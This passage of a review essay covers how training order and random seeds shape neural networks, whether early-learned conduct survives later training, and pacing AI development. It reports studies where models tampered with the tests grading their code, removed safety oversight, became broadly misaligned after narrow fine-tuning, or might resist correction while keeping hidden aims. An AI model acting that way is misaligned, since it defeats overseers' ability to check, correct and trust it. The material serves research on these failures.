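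Fort and colleagues' copies saw their examples in different orders for the rest of training, so the experiment couldn't show how small a difference is enough to separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies on the same examples in the same order, using software that did its arithmetic identically each time. When they altered neither copy, the finished networks matched exactly. They then made one small change to one copy's weights and trained both to the end.

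They measured the result mainly by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line between two networks. If θ and θ′ are the finished weights and ℓ is the loss, the barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

The first term is the loss of a mixture of the two networks, and the other two terms subtract the loss expected from the networks' individual losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4.

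For a network trained on small photographs for 25,000 steps, a nudge to the weights at the start reliably produced a large barrier, even when it was only 0.01 per cent as large as the starting weights. Changing a single weight was enough. The same nudges had much less effect when applied 125 steps later. Halfway through training, only a nudge about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier.

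Two networks can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w1 × w2, and the correct output is the input itself. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct output for every input. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the model always outputs 0, so on an input of 1 the squared error is 1, and so is the height of the barrier.

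Something similar happens in a larger network if two neurons swap roles. Kwok and colleagues therefore tried to remove the barrier by reordering one network's neurons, but none of the orders they tried helped. A better search might find one that does. But networks with a higher barrier between them also had less similar internal activity, which suggests that the nudge produced a real difference in what they learned.

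These networks didn't differ in quality. They classified between 88 and 90 per cent of new photographs correctly in all the settings the researchers tried. The comparison with a butterfly that causes a storm is a little loose, because in standard chaos theory a small gap grows exponentially, and neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights did so here.

Developers can reduce this sensitivity but perhaps not remove it. Networks were more stable if they were wide and shallow, trained on larger batches, or began training with a longer period of small steps. Even with a combination of these measures, a small change at the very start of training still led to loss barriers between the resulting networks.

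Pretrained networks are far harder to divert, though more pretraining doesn't always make them more resistant. On two of five language tasks, the most fully pretrained version of BERT was the easiest to divert during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on mathematics problems. In every case, nudges early in fine-tuning had more effect than later ones. Each new stage of training may therefore have its own early sensitive period, although each of these fine-tuning results averages only two runs.

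### Does further training remove the difference?

If training erased the effects of earlier differences quickly enough, they would not matter to the finished model. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* for one such difference, the overall size of the random starting weights. They trained a small image network from 25 starting-weight sizes, with ten seeds for each.

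When trained by plain gradient descent with small steps, the network classified at least 99.5 per cent of its training photographs correctly, whatever the size of its starting weights. But on new photographs, it scored 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights and 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 left the gap almost unchanged.

Extra training time did not close the gap, but a change of method did. Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, shrank it to about four points. Well-tuned gradient descent, with larger steps and weight decay, eliminated it, and the network scored 94.2 per cent. At least in these networks, the methods that developers choose for their good results also reduced or eliminated the effect of the starting size.

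This can be true even though Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay made networks *more* sensitive to a nudge. Das and colleagues compared scores, while Kwok and colleagues tested whether two runs ended in the same basin. A training method can bring every run to the same score even as the runs reach different solutions.

Varying the order of tasks is closer to what happens when a developer trains a model in stages. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

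Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, so without the third phase each network would be better at whichever digits it had seen last. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks scored at least 97 per cent and their scores were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this standard within 10,000 updates. On average, the two networks in a matched pair still gave different answers for 3.06 per cent of images.

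Three per cent is a large disagreement for networks that rarely made mistakes. After 10,000 updates, the average scores for the two orders were 98.60 and 98.48 per cent, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.74 per cent of images. Two networks with those scores can disagree on at most about 2.9 per cent. If Mutlu measured scores and disagreement on the same images, at most about an eighth of the images one network got wrong were also wrong for the other. The fine-tuned BERTs had far more mistakes in common, perhaps because they shared all of their pretraining. Some of the labels in their test were also arguably wrong, which would make every model look mistaken on the same examples.

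Mutlu also compared the networks' internal representations, the patterns of activity that an image produces inside a network. The comparison used a standard measure called CKA, which is 1 when two networks treat the same images as similar to one another and different from one another to the same degree. Mutlu's score is

1 − average CKA over two of the network's layers

so 0 would mean that the representations agreed perfectly. In the matched pairs the score averaged 0.139.

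In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates of shared training, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000, when each network had seen every shared example about 128 times. Five pairs are too few to show that the score was really rising, but it clearly wasn't falling towards zero.

Much the same information was available in both networks. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on the frozen representations, using 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average scores for the two orders differed by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples of each digit, they differed by 0.58 points. The order seems to have had more effect on how easily a new classifier could use the information than on whether the information was there.

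One possible cause is the kind of neuron. The usual kind, ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and training doesn't change its weights while it does. A neuron that an early task has switched off for most images may therefore stay off. Mutlu replaced these neurons with a type that still passes a small signal when its input is negative. After 50,000 updates, the difference in representation was 0.115 instead of 0.155, and the networks disagreed on 1.44 per cent of images instead of 2.56. The difference in representation was smaller in all five pairs, but the size of the reduction varied too much for a firm conclusion.

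This is a single author's study of small image networks. It shows that 50,000 shared updates don't erase an early difference, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the order of the tasks. Mutlu reports no pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but started slightly differently, and Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that such pairs would also disagree somewhat.

Mutlu also trained without weight decay. Weight decay made the two-weight models in the last section converge, and it helped erase the effect of starting size in Das and colleagues' networks. Mutlu's pairs might have converged with it too.

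### Repeated runs of language models

Experiments on image networks take little compute, but their results may not carry over to language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same text but differed in their starting weights and in how the software ordered and grouped the text.

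The runs mostly improved at the same pace and finished with similar accuracy, but two runs of the largest model ended up clearly worse than the others after their loss suddenly jumped during training. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before their test scores fell. These statistics aren't yet much use as a warning, though, since the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably.

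Single answers agreed much less well than overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two runs with different seeds typically had a κ of about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as it would be for random guesses among four options, they gave the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. κ was higher near the start of training, at about 0.7, and the researchers suspect this was because every model began by favouring the same wrong answers.

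*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of the same family of models, also finds that runs share a general course but differ in the details. All nine runs of a small language model went through a stage of training at which the model did worse than chance on sentences that repeat a name. Accuracy fell to 14.7 per cent in the worst run and 36.3 per cent in the best.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. It uses some training runs that change only the starting weights and others that change only the order of the text. The broad pattern was the same in both groups, although order may have mattered slightly more.

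Deliberately changing the order of training data has also had modest effects. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on text in random order with models trained on text in three orders based on measures of linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and differences in training stability narrowed as the models got larger. This gives some support to the view that size reduces path dependence. However, the study identified the phases from statistics of the training process, so models in the same phase could still have given different answers.

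Two studies tested whether a language model learns better if it is first trained on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, and got different results about how repeatable training is. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), this extra step raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds. Without it, the scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several natural languages, three runs of the same set-up varied so much that the step sometimes helped in one run and did harm in another. The first study used large batches, which may partly explain its consistency, as Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches made training more stable.

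The largest comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), covered 75 pretraining runs of models with a billion weights. It found that which prompts a model refused after safety training depended much more on the pretraining run than on its data. Repeating a run with the same seed changed which prompts the model refused almost as much as using a new seed.

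Two training runs with the same seed can produce different models because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which slightly changes how the result is rounded. If changing one initial weight can send a network to a different basin, these rounding differences may be able to do so too. So an exact copy of the training recipe may not be enough to reproduce a large model.

### Do models grow alike as they improve?

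The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get better, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Pictures and text are both partial records of the same world, so the most accurate models should represent it in much the same way. If so, the random seed and the laboratory that trained it would have little effect on how a very capable model represents the world.

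Some results from repeated runs fit this idea. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract information such as parts of speech and sentiment from their models' internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer of a language model was to its other layers, and the resulting patterns had a correlation of more than 0.99 between seeds.

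Neither result shows that two models represent a particular sentence in the same way. Two libraries can have the same number of rooms and the same books but arrange the books differently. Similarly, new classifiers could extract nearly the same information from the representations in Mutlu's networks, even though those representations still differed when measured with CKA.

Laboratories train on many of the same web pages and use similar designs, so models may grow alike more because of these shared choices than because they are learning about the same reality. Similarity scores are also averages over many inputs, so they could stay high even if two models differed completely on a rare kind of request.

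Even if the hypothesis is right about how models represent the world, it doesn't settle how they act, because models with the same knowledge can use it differently. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models presumably retained much of BERT's knowledge of English grammar, but some barely used it when the shortcut was available.

### Which differences should a developer expect?

The answer differs from property to property, and the evidence is much better for some properties than for others.

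| Property | How much repeated runs differ | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Usually little, apart from occasional failed runs | Researchers often train until the loss reaches a chosen level, which makes it similar by design |
| Accuracy on familiar tasks | Often by about a percentage point or less | Two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs were clearly worse, and an unusual training method can produce large gaps |
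| Single answers | On about 3 per cent of easy images, 7 per cent of sentence pairs and over a third of harder questions | The share depends on how hard the questions are |
| Internal representation | Much the same information, in a different arrangement | The result depends on the measure, and the most direct comparison used very small networks |
| Off-distribution behaviour | From almost nothing to 0 against 66 per cent correct | Researchers notice a difference only if they test the right inputs |

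Training directly reduces the loss, which usually improves accuracy on examples similar to the training data. It constrains individual answers less directly, because a model can make up for an error on one question by getting another right. It doesn't directly constrain answers to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Differences between runs are therefore largest on these inputs, where developers also have the fewest test results.

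These results support only part of the argument from high dimension. The networks usually reached a low loss wherever they started, but they didn't all end up at the same solution, even with ordinary training methods.

Much larger models might turn out more alike. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and the largest model they mention being trained repeatedly had seven billion weights and was trained ten times. The sizes tested so far don't show a clear trend. The effects of text order narrowed as models grew, but the only runs that failed in *PolyPythias* were of its largest model.

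Most of the differences would be harmless in practice. If two models are each right 98.5 per cent of the time, few customers will care that they misread different digits. The failure on swapped sentences is more worrying, because an ordinary test did not reveal it and models with nearly the same score relied on different rules. To find out which rule a model follows, a developer has to test it on inputs where the rules give different answers, and repeat the test for every new training run.

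## Does conduct learned early survive later training?

A developer who finds a fault in a half-trained model may hope that the rest of training will correct it. If it does, the fault can cause harm only until then, but otherwise it becomes part of the end state. Later training could also erase good conduct that the model learned early.

### Removed or only hidden

Later training can also hide a fault without removing it. For example, the two-weight model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is 1 if a request is harmful and x2 is 1 if it arrives in a chat window. The output measures how dangerous the model's answer is, with negative numbers for excessive caution, so the correct output is always 0. Early training has left the weights at (1, 0), so the model gives a dangerous answer to every harmful request.

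The developer now trains the model on harmful chat requests, represented by the input (1, 1). The loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent lowers them equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). Later, a customer trains the model on harmless chats, represented by the input (0, 1). This changes only w2, which returns to 0.

| Request | Output at first | After the developer's safety training | After the customer's harmless training |
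|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in chat | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, in chat | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

After safety training, testing the model with harmful requests in chat would reveal no fault, although half of the fault remains everywhere else. The customer's further training then brings half of the fault back in chat, even though it includes no harmful examples. Researchers therefore have to test the model in unfamiliar settings, or train it further on something harmless and see whether the conduct returns, to find out whether a later stage has removed it.

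### Ossification and critical periods

Researchers first tested whether early training limits later learning by studying skills. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write Python code, starting from random weights or from a model pretrained on ordinary text. Pretraining usually helped a great deal. For a model with 40 million weights trained on only 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python.

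That multiplier shrinks as the supply of Python grows, roughly in proportion to

1 / D^0.82

where D is the number of characters of Python. A hundred times as much Python divides the multiplier by about 44. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did worse with pretraining than without it, even after training on 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size can make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to have set the weights in a form that later data couldn't change enough. They didn't investigate whether better settings would have cured it, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

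A more recent paper, *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune*, reports that extended pretraining can also make a language model perform worse after post-training. Limiting how far post-training moves the weights reduces the damage, but it can limit what the model learns.

Ossification resembles an effect that *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille and Rovere, 2017) had reported in networks that learn from images. A temporary fault in the early training images could cause lasting damage, much as an untreated cataract in childhood can impair sight for life even if surgeons remove it later. Whether it did depended on when the fault began, how long it lasted and how large the network was. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm.

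*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much the same behaviour in networks whose layers only multiply and add. The smallest such network multiplies its input by two weights, w1 and w2. Each training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so if early training shrinks both, they change slowly afterwards.

Suppose the input is always 1, the output is the product of two equal weights and starts at 0.5, and each training step changes each weight by 0.01 times the slope of half the squared error. If the correct answer is 1 from the start, the output reaches 0.9 in about 110 steps. If the correct answer is 0 for the first 5,000 steps and 1 from then on, the output falls to about 0.01 and then takes about 340 steps to reach 0.9. Someone who stopped 200 steps after the switch would see an output of 0.35 and might conclude that the damage was permanent.

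Training schedules can add to this effect. Developers usually reduce the step size as training goes on, so later data can't move the weights as far. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the schedule after the period of training on faulty data almost closed the gap with a network trained on clean data throughout. At least in that experiment, the network could still learn most of what it had missed.

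### Good and bad stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects its conduct, rather than its skills, after post-training. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they added invented documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which AI systems behave either well or badly when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

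They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one, a model designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Choosing the second counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. Before post-training, the models made the misaligned choice at these rates:

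| What the model read | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text and bad stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text and good stories | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the difference in their behaviour remained afterwards. When told to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained earlier on good stories made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

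On questionnaires about traits such as narcissism, however, post-training removed most of the difference between the models. The model trained on stories of bad conduct throughout pretraining also ended with a lower rate of misalignment than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. If so, early exposure can affect the final model even if the early conduct doesn't survive.

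Adding the good stories late worked almost as well. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2 per cent for a model given the stories throughout its earlier training and 15.2 per cent for one given about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of that training. Bad stories added late did have a lasting effect. In Page's terms, this looks more like dependence on the recent path than on the early one.

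To test whether post-training had only hidden the models' earlier tendencies, Tice and colleagues trained them further on Python and multiple-choice questions, using nearly 1.9 million conversations. The models' rates of misalignment stayed close to their levels after post-training. The models did not revert towards what they had learned in pretraining, although earlier work by Ji and colleagues had suggested that language models tend to do so.

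The effect may have persisted in large part because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests from users, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The experiment doesn't show whether good stories would still have made much difference if post-training had addressed those subjects directly. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat each pretraining run with other seeds. A gap of 25 percentage points is large, but the jailbreak study described earlier found that even repeating a run could change which prompts a model refused.

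### When to start teaching safety

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more systematically. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. After 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, they began adding safety material, which included examples of refusing a request and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone.

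All the models then received the same post-training, including some safety training, and were afterwards trained on school mathematics problems. These problems are harmless, but earlier studies had found that even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, as the customer's chats did in the two-weight model.

The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining gave the safest models after post-training, and starting after about 20 per cent kept them safest after further training on mathematics. Sam and colleagues also tried SafeBeam, which generates several possible answers at once and drops those that seem about to need a warning label the model learned in pretraining. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

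Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Keeping harmful material away from a model evidently doesn't teach it what to refuse. This fits the odd result for bad stories, although removing discussion of AI did reduce misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

A model that starts seeing safety material earlier also sees more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate timing. But more material didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has its own effect. Part of what the models learned in pretraining survived both later stages, though no starting time was best for every use.

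### A narrow lesson can spread

A short period of bad training near the end can change a model's conduct much more abruptly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

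Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 17.7 per cent of the time after training on insecure code and 61.5 per cent of the time after training on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct code or correct advice had no such effect.

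Earlier good conduct did little to prevent later misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became misaligned to a similar degree as the ordinary version, so the safety training can't have helped much. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one previously trained on good stories.

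Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and the version with earlier safety training became considerably less misaligned than the one without it. They suspect the starting point matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts.

They also looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity, which they broke into many separate features. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in normal GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

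On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also picks up their other habits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which such traits appeared early in training and persisted. Pretraining may therefore leave a lasting set of characters, while later stages affect which of them the model plays.

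Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the starting model matters. Its internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well its answers to particular questions would score afterwards. By contrast, when they changed the schedule of the narrow training, no strong run learned the bad lesson equally well but behaved better in general.

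### A few good examples can reverse it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either correct code or correct health advice, using four examples per update.

| Updates | Misaligned answers, correct code | Misaligned answers, correct health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
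| 20 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Thirty-five updates use at most 140 examples, or about one for every 43 examples of insecure code. This is strong evidence that a model that has turned bad need not stay bad. The health advice worked almost as well, even though it was unrelated to the code that caused the problem.

The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misconduct became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with good code. Health advice seems to have stopped the misconduct from spreading but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

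Another way to suppress misconduct is to adjust a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the narrow training also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can make the model behave well. Such adjustments may suppress only some of the misconduct. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7 per cent. One method of steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent, and another lowered it to 20.8 per cent.

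Training on a few thousand bad examples overcame GPT-4o's safety training, and training on a hundred or so good examples then reversed most of that effect. Such easy reversal helps a developer only if the developer controls the last stage of training. A customer who can fine-tune the model after release could undo the developer's work.

An ordinary test also won't always reveal that a model needs repair. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once about a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. But the toxic persona was already noticeably more active when only 5 per cent were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment on the test.

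### Models that learn to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many have accidentally rewarded cheating. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to tamper with the tests used to check its code. The grader didn't detect the tampering, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80 per cent of the time. They compared it with a version trained under a stricter grader, which almost never cheated. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on either cheating or honest solutions.

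None of these models gave a single misaligned answer to the 44 questions. Other tests did show differences:

| Behaviour | o3-mini, cheating | o3-mini, honest | GPT-4o, cheating | GPT-4o, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as if it had used a tool it didn't have | 27.1% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Removing safety oversight to do a task better | 32.8% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Inventing facts about events it couldn't know of | 65.8% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

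A developer who relied on the 44 questions would have concluded that the cheating hadn't spread. The quick repair started from the model that wrote insecure code, so it doesn't show that a hundred good examples would remove this more limited kind of deception.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger effect. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's actual training, and then became broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which summarises that study, describes another experiment in which a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but showed no general change of character. Anthropic had also trained its model on synthetic documents, which may account for some of the difference.

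Inoculation prompting, the best-known preventive measure, works while the model is learning the bad behaviour. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the behaviour, so the model can treat it as a response to the instruction rather than as its normal way of acting. Tice and colleagues regard inoculation prompting and steering as the best current defences against emergent misalignment, and their own good stories offered no comparable protection.

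### More capable models

GPT-4o and o3-mini are well behind the leading models of 2026, and the models that Tice, Sam and their colleagues pretrained are far smaller still. Conduct learned early could be either more persistent or easier to reverse in larger models. Within the GPT-4o family, misconduct generally spread further in larger models, once they were large enough to answer coherently. Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification only in small models. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the pull of pretraining gets stronger with more weights and more data, but Tice and colleagues did not find that pull.

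Large developers also do much more post-training, a substantial part of which is now reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and they tested which of two written options a model would choose rather than what it would do with real tools. Wang and colleagues worked on an unusually easy fault, because they already knew what it was, another model could detect it in the answers, and the training that caused it was brief.

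A deceptive model of the kind Hubinger described could also give fewer misaligned responses after a few good examples while keeping the same aims. So the fact that misaligned behavior is easy to reverse in models that don't resist correction is weak evidence that it would be easy to reverse in models that might resist.

If some future models do resist training, good conduct learned early could matter more than these experiments suggest. A model that already behaves roughly as its developers want when post-training begins might be less likely to pick up a bad aim and then protect it. Tice and colleagues raise this as a possible benefit of good stories but leave testing it to future work.

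## Which features of the route can be chosen, and at what cost?

A developer can decide what data to train a model on and when to use it. Nobody has that much control over AI development as a whole, but governments, companies and research funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive, how quickly they come, and what kind of society people try to build in the meantime.

### Defences before dangers

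Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom thought a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail because somebody would develop it anyway, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. But he thought people could still affect how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before new biological weapons. He called this differential technological development.

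In the same paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people defend themselves against self-copying nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The argument depends on what people would do with the extra time if superintelligence came second, as some invented numbers show:

| Order | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
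|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 20% | 1% | 79.2% |
| Nanotechnology first, extra time wasted | 20% | 10% | 72.0% |
| Nanotechnology first, extra time spent on AI safety | 10% | 10% | 81.0% |

Nielsen suspects that few people today would consider building superintelligence a safety measure. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders how much such fashions determine which technologies seem protective. He is coming to think that using superintelligence defensively might prove essential, which he finds unsettling.

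Nielsen gives other examples of technologies that are hard to classify. A defensive shield against nuclear missiles may make a country more willing to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Implants that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments a way to control them. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side. Well-informed people often told Nielsen that the answer in such cases was obvious, but they gave opposite answers.

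Funders already pay for work under this label, so a mistake here could lead them to fund new dangers. The approach also has a political drawback. Nielsen points out that it treats more technology as the cure for technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it.

He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban that can't stop everyone may still be useful, just as most people lock their doors even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too costly to develop, without an outright ban.

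Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is a clear enough category to be useful over the long run, and wants independent people to keep reviewing what belongs in it. His doubts apply much less to modest, near-term measures. He accepts that flame-retardant building materials reduce risk, and replacing faulty hospital equipment before an AI model can exploit it surely does too.

### Three ways the change could begin

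Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers the order of changes within AI itself. AI might raise economic growth, put armies under tighter central control, cause mass unemployment or change how people decide what to believe. Whichever happens first will affect how well people cope with the rest. Forethought sketches three paths:

| Path | What happens first | What to prepare now |
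|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Very little, until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up growth in many industries, and people learn to manage them by trial and error | Laws and technical rules for agents with roughly human abilities, and ways to keep power balanced |
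| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust, and plans for large-scale cooperation |

On the silent path, AGI arrives in a world much like today's. On the turbocharged path, society has years of experience with capable agents and more money to spend on safety. But it may also have millions of angry unemployed people and a government that can't keep up with industry. On the epistemics-first path, leaders could understand their situation better than anyone can now, unless their AI advisers are misleading them.

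Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because superintelligence would arrive before any of the tools that might help people handle it. It therefore suggests speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as coordination tools. It also thinks people now have a special opportunity to influence the earliest changes, because they can predict those changes better than later ones and nobody in the future can do the work for them. More people will probably work on later problems, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

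Someone who thinks AGI matters far more than anything else might prefer to prepare for it directly, because it could arrive before other uses of AI have spread. And if the silent path really is silent, few other people will be preparing, so each person who does could have a large influence. Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to being able to transform other parts of life, that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. It also doubts that those who worry about the silent path are well placed to help if it happens. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about which order to expect or prefer.

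Events since then fit none of the three paths neatly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. This resembles the start of an intelligence explosion, but it has been far from silent.

### How much would a slower pace buy?

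In September 2026, Amodei answered that developers must slow down. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called his proposal "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

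He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. He proposed that evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

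Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models show the relevant faults, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

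At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the limit on self-improvement as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also notes this difference.

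A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a model takes 180 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for the next one. Ten generations would then take

180 + 90 + 45 + … ≈ 360 days

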